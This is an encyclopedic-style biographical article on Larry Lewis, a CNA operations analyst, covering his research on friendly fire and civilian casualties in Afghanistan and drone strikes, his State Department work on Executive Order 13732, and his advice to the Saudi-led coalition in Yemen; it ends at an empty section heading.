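# Larry Lewis: from operations analyst to founder of CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI

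## Who is Larry Lewis, and how did a chemist come to study military operations?

Larry Lewis is an American operations analyst at CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that works mainly for the US Navy and the Defense Department. He studied how US forces came to kill civilians in Afghanistan, advised the State Department on civilian protection from 2015 to 2017, and founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence in 2017. He brought evidence from real strikes to the debate on military AI. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Lewis described a widespread belief in those meetings that human control over the final decision to fire would take care of the risks (CNA, 2018). He disagreed, having spent years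 studying cases in which a person made that decision and killed the wrong people.

Lewis trained as a chemist, with a Bachelor of Science in chemistry from the College of William and Mary and a doctorate from Rice University. His current CNA biography, *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, gives the doctoral field as quantum chemistry. An older CNA biography, *Larry Lewis*, and Just Security's contributor page, also titled *Larry Lewis*, give it as physical chemistry. The labels are compatible because chemists usually count quantum chemistry, which applies quantum mechanics to atoms and molecules, as a branch of physical chemistry. The biographies do not date his degrees.

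In *Larry Lewis* (2021), a short, admiring profile in the trade publication AI Magazine, Lewis said of his change of career, "The world is now my laboratory." He said he went to battlefields for context and for data to challenge common assumptions about civilian casualties. His comments explain what he liked about the work, but not when or why he left chemistry.

### CNA and operations analysis

Lewis's move from chemistry to military analysis had precedent, because CNA has hired chemists from the beginning. CNA dates back to April 1942, when Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to gather scientists to help the US Navy fight German submarines. According to *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), CNA's admiring history of itself, officers showed the first recruits a roomful of reports from failed submarine hunts. The scientists read a handful, asked for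 a week to think, and came back with a theory of search. They then wanted better data to test it.

This is operations analysis, which Morse called operations research. It uses data from real operations and exercises to find out what works and why. In one early case, American aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode as deep as 75 feet. Morse's group calculated that by the time a submarine had dived that far, nobody could tell which way it had turned, and advised a setting of 25 feet. The Navy also banned attacks on submarines that had been under for more than 30 seconds. The aircraft's kill rate rose fivefold without any new weapon.

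CNA still teaches new analysts one of the search equations from that war:

p = 1 − e^(−SRt/A)

Here p is the chance of finding the target, SRt is the area the searcher sweeps in time t, and A is the whole area where the target may be. A searcher who sweeps a total area equal to A at random has a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, because the rest of the effort goes over water already searched.

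Morse also insisted, despite resistance from the Navy, on sending civilians to the bases where the aircraft flew. CNA has kept the practice. Its field representatives are analysts who work inside a military command, often for a year or more. They collect data firsthand and brief the commander, but answer to CNA for their analysis. The arrangement is meant to produce unwelcome findings. Jacinto Steinhardt, a chemist who directed the group for 16 years after the war, taught his analysts that universal praise from the officers was a sign of bad work. In Korea, Boroughs recounts, pilots assumed that the last aircraft in an attack formation ran the greatest risk from anti-aircraft fire, but two analysts checked the losses and found the opposite.

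Universities and institutes ran CNA under contract for decades before it became independent in 1990. It runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development centre, which is a privately run body that does research for a government sponsor under a standing arrangement. CNA's president, Katherine McGrady, holds a doctorate in polymer chemistry and served as a field representative in the 1991 Gulf War. *Our Leadership* lists two more senior figures at CNA with doctorates in chemistry and time in the field, so Lewis was one of several chemists there who moved into studying military operations.

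Lewis had joined CNA by the late 1990s, but the evidence does not allow a more exact date. A CNA press release of 12 April 2018 said that he had spent more than 20 years there, working on subjects that included civilian casualties and fratricide (CNA 2018). That would mean he arrived no later than spring 1998. But the count seems to include his two years at the State Department, and if those years should be excluded, he must have joined by about 1996. The release is also careless with dates, placing a 2010 US helicopter strike on civilians in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2003.

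### Fratricide and combat identification

Lewis first studied fratricide, or friendly fire, which is the accidental killing of one's own or allied forces, along with combat identification, which means telling friend, enemy and civilian apart. At a 2021 panel discussion held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said he had begun with major combat operations, which he studied through exercises and evaluations. CSIS published the discussion as *Improving Civilian Protection in Conflict*.

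This was a pressing topic in the 1990s. Friendly fire accounted for about 17 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Garamone's Pentagon news article *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999). Major Bill McKean, who managed a programme to test identification technology, told Garamone that US weapons could kill at ranges where their crews could not tell friend from foe. A gunner at that range may hit his own side if he fires on a guess, but waiting until he is sure may let the enemy shoot first.

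Combat identification is meant to make forces more effective as well as to prevent accidents. In a paper on the historical record of fratricide, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) ranked operational effectiveness as its first aim and reducing fratricide as its second, though they granted that the second gets the attention. Lewis made a similar argument at the CSIS event, where he said that US forces are worse at combat identification than they believe, and that this weakness would hurt them in any kind of war, however many civilians were present.

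There is very little evidence of what he found in those first years. The lists of his work that CNA and Just Security have put online start in 2017 and 2018, and they don't include his fratricide studies. The remaining sources are the line in the press release and his own recollections.

One of those recollections concerns a high-profile fratricide event in 2003 that, Lewis told the CSIS audience, "basically froze the operational chain of command for over 12 hours". He did not name the event. During the invasion of Iraq that spring, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to a study of automated weapons by CNAS, another Washington think tank. Lewis may have meant one of these incidents or something else, so the 12-hour figure rests on his word. He argued that such an error does damage well beyond the deaths it causes, because a headquarters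 stops running the war while it finds out what went wrong. He thought a single incident with civilian dead could do the same in a future major war. That is plausible, but one unnamed case is weak evidence for it.

The step from studying friendly fire to studying civilian deaths depends on a distinction Lewis has drawn throughout his career between the two main ways civilians die in military attacks. In collateral damage, the attacker correctly identifies a military target but also harms civilians nearby. In misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians for a lawful target. Lewis explained the distinction to the BBC in August 2018, after an air strike in Yemen.

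Collateral damage and misidentification call for different remedies. A smaller bomb, or a strike at an hour when the street is empty, will reduce collateral damage. Neither protects a family that a drone crew has mistaken for a group of fighters, because the crew is aiming at the family. That mistake happens before the strike, when someone concludes from incomplete information that the people are enemies.

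Most people would describe a friendly-fire incident the same way, which is why Lewis called fratricide "really a similar problem with targeting". Fratricide and civilian harm clearly share some causes. Lewis (2017) gave an example in *Decade of War*, a paper on the campaign against Islamic State. Coalition partners whose systems could not exchange data digitally each saw only part of the battlefield, which raised the risk to both friendly troops and civilians. If the cause is shared, better identification should protect both groups and leave more weapons to use against the enemy. Lewis drew this conclusion from Afghanistan, where analysts found that forces had mistaken civilians for combatants in many of the cases they examined.

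The parallel between fratricide and civilian casualties has limits. Much of the technology for preventing fratricide tags and tracks an army's own forces, for example with transponders on vehicles, but civilians carry no tags. Civilian deaths are also easier for an army to miss than the deaths of its own soldiers, so an analyst can apply the same theory of the error but has much less data. Lewis told the CSIS audience that in Iraq and Syria, 58 percent of the civilian harm that the US government eventually acknowledged had come to light through outsiders rather than military reports.

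### JCOA and the "Decade of War" report

Lewis's next known post, as CNA's field representative at JCOA, gave him access to data of that kind. JCOA was the military's joint office for drawing lessons from current operations. It was called the Joint Center for Operational Analysis under US Joint Forces Command, and Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis once it was part of the Joint Staff. Lewis was almost certainly there by 2010, because CNA's *2010 Year in review* credits an unnamed field representative at JCOA with several studies of civilian casualties and with being lead analyst on the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, a role CNA elsewhere gives to Lewis. He later signed *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* as "CNA Representative, Joint Staff J7, JCOA", J7 being the directorate for joint force development. CNA says that he spent a decade leading studies of this sort but gives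 no dates. If the decade ended when he left for the State Department in 2015, it began around 2005.

A lessons-learned study examines an operation, often one still under way, to change how the forces work. *The Importance of Lessons Learned in Joint Force Development* (DeFilippi, Nowak and Baylor, 2018) describes how the Joint Staff makes one. A command in the field usually asks for the study. A team deploys, interviews people, watches the operation and analyses what it has collected while the results can still be of use. The command gets immediate feedback, and the Joint Staff gets material for longer-term changes in doctrine, training, equipment or policy. The team checks the study with the command, which may release it or keep it for internal use.

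This last rule helps explain why the public knows so little of what Lewis wrote in these years. DeFilippi and colleagues, who themselves worked in the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, also concede that a study's effect is often hard to measure because the benefits build up slowly.

The main exception to this obscurity is JCOA's *Decade of War, Volume I: Enduring Lessons from the Past Decade of Operations* (2012). General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked the military to learn the lessons of the ten years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the catalogue summary in beSpacific's *Decade of War*, JCOA reviewed 46 of its studies from 2003 onwards, on subjects from the invasion of Iraq to disaster relief in Haiti, and condensed more than 400 findings into 11 themes. It did no new fieldwork. Specialists from across the Defense Department debated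 the draft for a week in May 2012, and JCOA published it on 15 June. The report appeared under JCOA's name, but CNA's 2017 paper identifies Lewis as its primary author.

Its overall verdict was that the United States spent the first half of the decade applying a strategy and a force built for a different enemy, with many missteps, and adapted in the second half. The 11 themes, in plain words, were these:

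- Leaders misread the kind of conflict they were in, so forces and goals did not fit it.
- Methods designed for conventional war often failed in other operations.
- The United States was slow to grasp how much public information and its own account of events mattered.
- It planned and resourced transitions badly, both between strategies and between operations.
- Policy, doctrine, training and equipment suited major combat, and changing them in mid-war was expensive.
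- Special operations forces and general-purpose forces achieved more when they worked together.
- Government departments took part unevenly in planning, training and operations.
- Coalition members' differing interests, resources and policies strained their unity.
- Work with the host nation's forces paid off, but did not always get the priority or money it needed.
- Hostile states used proxies.
- Individuals and small groups used technology to cause disruption close to what a state can cause.

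Civilian casualties come up within the other themes rather than as a separate one. *Decade of War* (Szafranski, 2013), a review essay by a retired Air Force colonel, picked out the passages that concern air power, including those on the need to prevent civilian harm from air strikes and the value of giving units more surveillance. The surveillance would help units both identify a target positively and check for potential collateral damage, which correspond to the two halves of Lewis's distinction.

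DeFilippi and colleagues write that the Army used the report as a framework for reviewing its organisation, training and equipment, that military colleges added it to their curriculum, and that it influenced how the United Nations approached protecting civilians in peacekeeping. They were writing about their own division's product, and they do not say what the Army changed as a result.

Szafranski found the lessons "straightforward and valuable" but objected to the word "enduring". He argued that no lesson of war endures, because each generation has to learn for itself and leaders are free to ignore what their predecessors wrote down. He preferred to treat lessons as hypotheses open to rebuttal.

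In January 2017 President Trump asked for a new plan against Islamic State, including changes to any US rules on the use of force that were stricter than international law required. Lewis responded in his 2017 paper with six of the lessons the Joint Staff had published in 2012. He wrote that forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had already found that meeting the legal minimum did not protect American interests, because civilian deaths reduced their freedom of action and helped terrorist groups win local support.

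By 2021 Lewis had an explanation for the forgetting, drawn from Theo Farrell, who studies how armies adapt. American and British forces are very good at improvising once a war has begun. Lewis told the CSIS audience that because these forces trust themselves to work it out again next time, they feel little need for institutional memory.

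## What did Lewis find about civilian deaths in Afghanistan?

Lewis found that US and allied forces in Afghanistan killed civilians mainly because they mistook them for fighters. Orders to take more care did little as long as the generals who issued them misunderstood how the deaths happened. By the time Lewis completed his main study in 2010, two commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in the country, had tried and failed to solve the problem with directives.

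### The directives

A tactical directive is a commander's order on when and how troops may use force, often stricter than the law requires. General Dan McNeill issued one in 2007, when civilian deaths began to harm the campaign and relations with the Afghan government. His successor, General David McKiernan, issued several more. International forces still caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008, 39 percent of the total, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. Lewis told the CSIS audience that both generals cared about the problem but did not understand it.

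ISAF also had trouble finding out whom it had killed. According to Thomas Gregory's *Calibrating violence* (2022), officials first reported that a gunship attack on the village of Azizabad in August 2008 had killed no civilians, then five, and eventually 33. UN investigators found convincing evidence of about 90 civilian deaths. McKiernan responded by creating a tracking cell, which began as two people with a spreadsheet. Lewis told Gregory that its first purpose was to manage "reputational risk", because officials could not contest an allegation without knowing what had happened.

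On 4 May 2009 US forces used air power in a battle with the Taliban near the village of Gerani, in Bala Balouk district. U.S. Central Command (2009) investigated and confirmed that the battle had caused civilian casualties. Lewis treats Bala Balouk as the turning point. General Stanley McChrystal took command soon afterwards and issued his own directive in July, telling commanders to weigh the gain from an air strike in a residential area against the civilian casualties it could cause.

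Accounts differ on how much this changed the rules. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who spoke alongside Lewis at the CSIS event, remembered it as an order not to fire unless fired upon. Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, wrote that the directive did not differ substantively from earlier ones. He thought it worked better because McChrystal and the officers below him kept pressing it, so units applied it consistently and found their own ways to carry it out.

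### The Joint Civilian Casualty Study

Lewis wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study (August 2010) with Sarah Sewall of Harvard University for JCOA, the military's lessons-learned office. General David Petraeus had requested it. The full study is classified, but an unclassified executive summary is public, and Lewis drew on the findings in later papers.

In a 2015 article, quoted in the Geographical Imaginations blog post *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explained what was new about his study. From 2006 to 2009, he wrote, the military investigated each bad strike, changed its guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but such strikes continued. His study was independent, so it could challenge what the forces in the field took for granted. It also examined every potential incident over several years, which made it possible to see which errors recurred, and compared how often different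 forces harmed civilians.

Soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy follow a series of steps, called "escalation of force", that go from warning an approaching driver to shooting. Existing doctrine and much of the equipment addressed one cause of civilian casualties, which the military knew from Bosnia, but Lewis found that most of the Afghan incidents had a different cause. He reports that casualties fell once commanders amended the guidance. The study also identified misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, although the military had put far more effort into reducing collateral damage.

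In his preface, Petraeus called avoiding civilian casualties a central challenge in Afghanistan and Iraq, and predicted that "it will be a challenge in any future conflict as well".

The study cannot account for all of the later fall in deaths, because McChrystal's directive preceded it by more than a year. Lewis dates the first improvement to 2009. He attributes the largest to a directive that Petraeus issued after taking command of ISAF in 2010, and says it reflected lessons from past incidents. But in Gregory's references, that directive is dated 4 August 2010 and the study 31 August. Petraeus may well have heard the findings early, since JCOA teams briefed commanders as they worked. Lewis does not say which provisions came from the study, so its share of the improvement is unclear.

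### How the mistakes happened

In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, his 2013 paper for JCOA, Lewis condensed four years of this work into nine lessons. Most of them follow from his account of misidentification.

Troops could fire in self-defence at anyone who showed hostile intent. The Taliban wore no uniforms, so soldiers had to judge intent from behaviour. A man digging beside a road might be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and a driver who ignored a warning might be an attacker or might not have understood it. Many attacks that killed civilians began with such a guess.

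In *Improving Lethal Action*, Lewis reconstructed one such case from the military's investigation. Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team in Uruzgan province received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried the attackers. Over the next three and a half hours, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres away. A pickup truck joined them.

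Imagery analysts at another base were watching the same video and reported children, whom they also described as adolescents. The drone crew passed this on to the ground team as "teenagers", and later as "military aged males". When the analysts said the vehicles seemed to be leaving, the crew suggested the convoy might be circling round the team. The analysts' typed messages reached the crew and a headquarters in Kandahar, but the soldiers on the ground could not read them. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, and stopped when the pilots saw people running away in the bright clothing that Afghan women wear. The strike killed 15 to 21 civilians, according to Geographical Imaginations.

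Lewis explained the case with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes and disaster follows when the holes line up. The team could not locate the enemy it had been warned about. The drone crew overruled people trained to read imagery, though it had no such training itself. It judged the third vehicle hostile only because it had joined the other two. Under the US rules of engagement, an "imminent" threat did not have to be immediate, so vehicles 12 kilometres away could count.

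The case also shows how a commander could follow ISAF's guidance on preventing civilian deaths and still kill civilians. Until 2010, ISAF's efforts to prevent such deaths from air strikes concentrated on compounds, the walled homes of Afghan villages. The Uruzgan victims were travelling by road, and an air strike on fuel tankers in Kunduz in September 2009 also killed civilians outside any compound.

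Lewis's remedy starts with recording civilian casualties. ISAF had no reliable figures until 2009, the eighth year of the war, so commanders could not tell which mistakes were common. As an example of what records could show, Gregory cites ISAF data that listed 388 civilians killed or injured in escalation-of-force incidents, which made checkpoints almost as dangerous as air strikes. Commanders then told troops to slow traffic with barriers and to carry non-lethal means of warning drivers.

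The next steps are to write guidance that addresses the causes and to train soldiers to follow it. Before 2009, preparation often consisted of a lawyer's briefing on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Later courses had troops rehearse checkpoint procedures and work through dilemmas from real incidents. Lewis also wanted them to practise "tactical patience", or waiting for more information when the situation allows. Long-range optics can help soldiers tell a farm tool from a rifle.

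Militaries did not pass these lessons on well from one war to the next. US forces in Iraq had recorded more than 500 civilian casualties from escalation-of-force incidents in the first half of 2005, but what they learned there did not seem to reach forces in Afghanistan. The Afghan lessons about air strikes also did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

### Did protecting civilians cost lives or missions?

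Lewis's most consequential claim in the 2013 paper is that the available data suggested a "win-win", in which protecting civilians caused no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among friendly forces. The paper gives no figures for this. It refers readers to JCOA's earlier studies, the main one being the classified study from 2010.

Other research supports part of the claim. Gregory describes the work of Radha Iyengar, an economist who analysed ISAF's data for McChrystal's staff. She and her colleagues estimated that avoiding one incident with at least two civilian casualties would mean six fewer insurgent attacks over the next six weeks. Afghan opinion may explain this. According to *Recounting the Dead*, an article in the journal *Armed Forces & Society*, Afghans withdrew support from ISAF when it harmed civilians but did not punish the Taliban in the same way.

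This makes it plausible that restraint protects soldiers over time, but it does not show that the rules added no risk. A soldier who is refused an air strike faces the danger now, while the benefit of fewer attacks comes later and may go to another unit. McChrystal accepted in his directive that restraint carried greater risks for troops, but argued that alienating the population carried far greater ones. Some soldiers complained of fighting with one hand tied behind their backs. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*, the summary of a 2016 report, rejects the claim that civilian protection put US forces at great risk, saying it lacks any empirical evidence. That is a fair point against the critics, but it does not show that the rules were safe for troops.

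Lewis's paper lacks the best test, a comparison of firefights in which commanders refused air or artillery support with similar ones in which they granted it. Even that comparison would give only an average, which could not show whether the rules led to deaths in a particular battle. ISAF was also changing its troop numbers, training and tactics during these years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one directive.

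Lewis's later figures suggest that the two goals can be achieved together but aren't always. In *Improving Lethal Action*, he used press-based counts to measure how often US counterterrorism strikes in Yemen and Pakistan hit senior leaders and how often they killed civilians from 2012 to 2014. Of the six yearly results, only Pakistan in 2013 improved on both measures. In Yemen in 2012, strikes killed civilians less often but also hit fewer of the leaders they targeted. Results in Yemen worsened on both measures over the next two years. Lewis wanted the government to repeat the analysis with its own data.

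### The drone study

In 2013 Lewis applied the same approach to drones in a study called *Drone Strikes: Civilian Casualty Considerations*, using classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. JCOA released only a summary, which Geographical Imaginations reproduced in *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan* (2013). Drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement" than strikes by crewed aircraft. The number of casualties per incident was about the same for both.

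Some news reports took this to mean that drones had caused ten times as many casualties. Lewis corrected the misreading in a reply to the blog. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. The tenfold figure compares how often engagements became incidents. Drones accounted for only about 5 or 6 percent of weapon releases in Afghanistan, so their total toll could still be lower. The numbers in this example are invented:

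| Invented example | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engagements | 1,000 | 60 |
| Engagements that harm civilians (incidents) | 10 | 6 |
| Incidents per engagement | 1% | 10% |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Total civilian casualties | 40 | 24 |

Each drone engagement here is ten times as likely to harm civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft, but crewed aircraft harm more civilians overall because they attack far more often.

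The finding clashed with a speech President Obama had made that May. He said conventional air power and missiles were "far less precise than drones, and likely to cause more civilian casualties". The study undercut his reasoning, because precision does not prevent misidentification. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, went too far in reporting that the study directly refuted him, because Obama was defending strikes outside declared war zones and Lewis had measured strikes in Afghanistan.

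In an article with Holewinski in the journal PRISM, Lewis said one reason for the difference was that drone crews and analysts received limited training in avoiding civilian harm. He did not blame the aircraft itself. The published summary does not rule out other explanations. Drones may have flown different kinds of missions or attacked more ambiguous targets. Sorting strikes by the aircraft that fired also hides drones' role in other attacks. In Uruzgan, a drone crew supplied false information, but crewed helicopters fired the missiles. Lewis told the blog that he would not expect the same ratio in every time and place, but he thought the underlying risks would persist unless they were addressed.

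### The strikes in Pakistan

Lewis next asked whether similar errors could explain the government's low casualty figures for its covert drone campaign in Pakistan. In February 2013 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had put the civilian toll from drones in "single digits" a year, as emptywheel recounts in *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan* (2013). According to CNA's abstract of Lewis's April 2014 report, *Drone Strikes in Pakistan: Reasons to Assess Civilian Casualties*, the available data pointed to higher numbers than official statements suggested.

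Lewis's explanation was that officials could undercount civilian deaths without lying. Militants lived among civilians and looked like them, and crews who mistook civilians for militants would also record them as militants after killing them. The usual check was more video from the air, which could repeat the mistake. The PRISM article describes Afghan cases in which forces believed that everyone they had hit was a combatant, until investigators found that many or all were civilians. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, called the Pakistan report "remarkably balanced" for explaining the gap through institutional habits and methods of estimation.

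*Improving Lethal Action* relied on public counts, which depend on how the counter classifies the dead. Lewis treated people of unknown status as civilians, as international humanitarian law requires in cases of doubt. Based on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's lowest estimates, the report gives 416 civilians killed in 384 strikes in Pakistan up to mid-2014, and civilians died in 19 percent of those strikes.

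The same source also supports the defenders of drones, at least for the later years. A guest post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (2013), cited the Bureau's estimate that about 65 strikes between January 2012 and July 2013 had killed at least 308 people, only four of them civilians. Lewis's charts show the rate in Pakistan falling to zero in 2013. Feinstein's figure was therefore plausible for the period just before she gave it, but not for the campaign as a whole. The improvement fits Lewis's argument that how forces choose and check targets matters more than which aircraft they use.

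Lewis recommended that the government analyse past strikes to find out how many civilians died and why. He also wanted Congress to oversee the figures, as Galey (2014) reported for the Bureau. In 2016 he expanded on the subject in a book with Diane Vavrichek, *Rethinking the Drone War*.

### Counting as a weapon

Gregory, a political scientist at the University of Auckland, objects to the purpose this work served. He interviewed more than 20 people from the coalition, including commanders and members of the tracking cell, and concluded that ISAF counted civilian deaths to "calibrate" its violence, so that commanders could use enough force to kill insurgents without killing so many civilians that they lost the war. He argues that this counting made Afghans a means to an end and supported the illusion that enough data could make war humane.

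There is good evidence about the motive for tracking civilian harm. Lewis himself said the tracking cell began as a tool for answering allegations, and the effort shrank when protecting civilians stopped being a strategic priority. In 2018, coalition aircraft dropped more than 7,362 bombs on Afghanistan and killed at least 536 civilians, after ISAF's successors had cut the staff who tracked the harm.

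Gregory also found that a 2010 ISAF briefing slide defined civilian casualties as the number of women and children killed or injured, a flaw that bears directly on Lewis's main finding. That definition would exclude a male farmer whom a drone crew mistook for a fighter. If ISAF used it more widely, its data would have missed many of the civilians killed because they were mistaken for fighters.

Still, Gregory accepts that the measures reduced harm, and he does not want armies to stop counting. Saving an Afghan's life matters even if the commander's motive was to avoid a strategic setback. Lewis's argument was also ethical as well as military. He and Holewinski wrote that protecting civilians only when outside pressure demanded it was "neither strategically smart nor ethically acceptable".

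The strategic argument may also have been the one that persuaded the military. According to *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of US air strikes in Afghanistan, the military made serious efforts to spare civilians only when its doctrine stressed winning the population's support. Demands from humanitarian groups and politicians for more transparency had little immediate effect. This supports Gregory's account of why the military acted, and it helps explain why Lewis addressed commanders in terms of their mission. It also means that protection could lapse when the doctrine changed. As a safeguard, Lewis's 2013 paper proposed a permanent advocate for the issue within the US military, whose work would not depend on a particular war or general.

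## What did Lewis do at the State Department, and what became of the policy?

Lewis was the State Department's senior advisor on civilian protection from 2015 until May 2017, serving the Assistant Secretary for Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. The job let him help turn the lessons of his Afghan studies, which he had written for generals, into policy for the whole government. He worked on the executive order on civilian casualties that President Obama signed on 1 July 2016. He also advised the Saudi-led coalition bombing Yemen and joined discussions among US agencies about the war.

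Lewis left the State Department four months into the Trump administration. According to The Intercept's *Here's Mike Pompeo's Memo Justifying U.S. Assistance to Saudi Arabia* (2018), he "was pushed out" while Rex Tillerson was Secretary of State. The article does not say who made the decision or why, and Lewis's own account gives only the date.

### Executive Order 13732

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13732* (2016) has five sections:

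- Section 1 sets out the reasoning. Protecting civilians is consistent with using force effectively, and as a matter of policy the United States holds itself to stricter standards than the law of war requires.
- Section 2 lists what agencies should do. They should train people with simulations that include civilians, acquire surveillance systems and weapons that help tell civilians from fighters, and take precautions such as warnings or a change in the timing of an attack. When civilians die, agencies should investigate using outside information as well as their own, acknowledge responsibility and offer condolences, including payments. They should also share these practices with foreign partners and keep in touch with the Red Cross and other organisations.
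- Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence to publish a report by 1 May each year on strikes against terrorist targets outside "areas of active hostilities". It had to give the number of strikes, estimates of the combatants and non-combatants killed, and general reasons why the government's figures differed from those of independent groups.
- Section 4 has the National Security Council staff convene agencies to discuss trends in civilian casualties and possible improvements. They may not take up specific incidents there.
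- Section 5 limits the rest. The order gives nobody a right to sue, leaves commanders' authority as it was, and does not change priorities for collecting intelligence or buying weapons.

Most of this is a statement of good practice. Agencies must follow Section 2 only as far as doing so is "consistent with mission objectives", and Section 5 means that the passage on better surveillance did not give surveillance higher priority in any budget. The yearly report was the only duty with a deadline, and outsiders could easily see whether the government had met it.

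Accounts of Lewis's part in the order vary. CNA says on one page that he "authored" it, while its *Civilian Harm Mitigation* calls him "a primary author". Lewis claimed less in a March 2019 article for Just Security, writing that he had "helped to create and apply" the order. His wording is the safest of the three because many people work on an order that binds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and CNA has an interest in its analyst's reputation.

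His influence on the content is easier to trace. In the same article, Lewis wrote that Section 2 started from a 2013 Joint Staff report on lessons from Afghanistan. He did not say who wrote the report, but the description fits his own *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, published that year.

Section 4 also came from Afghanistan. After the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, NATO sent its casualty database to the Joint Staff every month. In January 2011, Joint Staff analysts saw civilian casualties rising in two types of operation and told General Petraeus's staff. NATO adjusted those operations, and the increases soon reversed. Lewis offers this as proof that an army can correct itself in near real time. But this is a single episode, described by someone close to the work, and a sudden rise in casualties may reverse without any intervention.

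### Advising the Saudi-led coalition

The coalition went to war against Yemen's Houthi rebels in March 2015, and American tankers were soon refuelling its jets. Lewis trained Saudi pilots, The Intercept reported, and helped form the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, which examined strikes suspected of harming civilians. The State Department's advisers had recommended such a body, modelled on one NATO used in Afghanistan, and the coalition launched it in May 2016.

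Lewis says the team's purpose was to help the coalition learn from its strikes, though critics often judged it as a court and faulted it for not being independent. When he worked with its members in 2016, he found that they could identify some of the things that put civilians at risk. They complained to him that the coalition would not act on their findings. The US government did not press for those specific changes either, and made only general calls for better protection of civilians. American and British officers did not supervise the bombing. Lewis said in a 2019 television documentary, quoted by CNA, that in his time they were on the operations floor only by invitation.

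The results were poor. Fighting resumed in August 2016 after a somewhat better start to the year, and the coalition then bombed a funeral hall, causing more civilian casualties than any other incident of the war up to 2018.

In August 2018 a coalition jet bombed a school bus and killed dozens of children. Congress had just passed a law that tied American refuelling to a certification that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were acting to reduce harm to civilians. Funds for the refuelling would have stopped automatically without a certification or a waiver, according to Just Security's *Annotation of Sec. Pompeo's Certification of Yemen War*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified in September, citing four measures. Lewis, who knew most of them first-hand, responded a week later in Just Security's *Grading the Pompeo Certification on Yemen War and Civilian Protection*.

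| Measure Pompeo cited | When it began | Lewis's objection |
|---|---|---|
| List of sites not to bomb | 2015 | The coalition did not always use it for strikes it had not planned in advance |
| Changes to the rules of engagement | Late 2015 | The changes were relatively minor |
| Joint Incidents Assessment Team | May 2016 | The coalition did not act on its findings |
| Course on the law of war and targeting | Announced June 2017 | It repeated training that the coalition had received since 2015 |

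Lewis helped bring about the last of these. Before the United States agreed to a $750 million training package for the Saudi air force, Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked him for his opinion. Lewis replied that it was the same as the previous package, so it made sense if they were happy with the outcome in Yemen. Officials then added the course. By 2018 he did not expect the course to achieve much, because an army can comply with the law and still kill large numbers of civilians.

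Pompeo conceded in his memo that civilian casualties were "far too high" and that the coalition had not fully carried out its reforms. He argued that American support was helping to defeat al-Qaeda and Islamic State in Yemen and to counter Iran. Defense Secretary James Mattis said the two countries were "making every effort" to reduce casualties. The strategic reasons to keep refuelling the jets are not evidence that the coalition was protecting civilians, which was the issue under the law.

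The dates are the strongest part of Lewis's case. Three of the four measures were in place before the fighting resumed in August 2016, so they were hardly evidence that the coalition had improved since then. They may still have saved some lives, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without them.

### The loss of Section 3

In March 2019 President Trump revoked Section 3. A National Security Council spokesman called such reports "superfluous" (Vinopal, 2019, *How Trump changed the Obama-era rule on reporting civilian airstrike deaths*). The claim had some merit, because Congress had by then required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties from all its operations every year, including the wounded and a breakdown by region, neither of which Section 3 required.

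Lewis agreed that the Pentagon's part of the old report was largely redundant. But the law passed by Congress covered only the Pentagon, so the public lost its only regular figure that included strikes by other agencies, notably the CIA. The public also lost the estimate of combatants killed, which readers could compare with the civilian toll.

Lewis also suggested that an unstated motive may have been fear of revealing the CIA's share of the strikes. When officials drafted the order, some feared that outsiders would use the figures to trace particular covert strikes, so Section 3 combined every agency's strikes into one total. Once the Pentagon published its own numbers, a reader could in principle subtract them from that total to estimate the CIA's share.

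The reports had never been very informative. The first one after the order put civilian deaths since 2009 at 64 to 116, while independent groups counted more than 250.

Lewis was more concerned about what had happened to the rest of the order. Section 4 was supposed to make the government notice when casualties rose. The civilian casualty rate in Iraq and Syria rose sharply in 2017, and he saw no sign that anyone had adjusted operations in response. He wanted Congress to require a report on these trends, perhaps quarterly, and to commission an independent review of strikes outside declared war zones.

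The problems began before Trump took office. Commanders set a cap on the number of civilian deaths they will accept in a strike, and Lewis told PBS in 2018 that the military had raised it in late 2016, months after Obama issued his order. At the CSIS event in 2021, Lewis said that Obama had cared deeply about civilian casualties and set a strong policy for counterterrorism strikes, but that his administration never checked whether it worked. Obama's order, without Section 3, was still in force in October 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

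### The RAND assessment and the 58 percent figure

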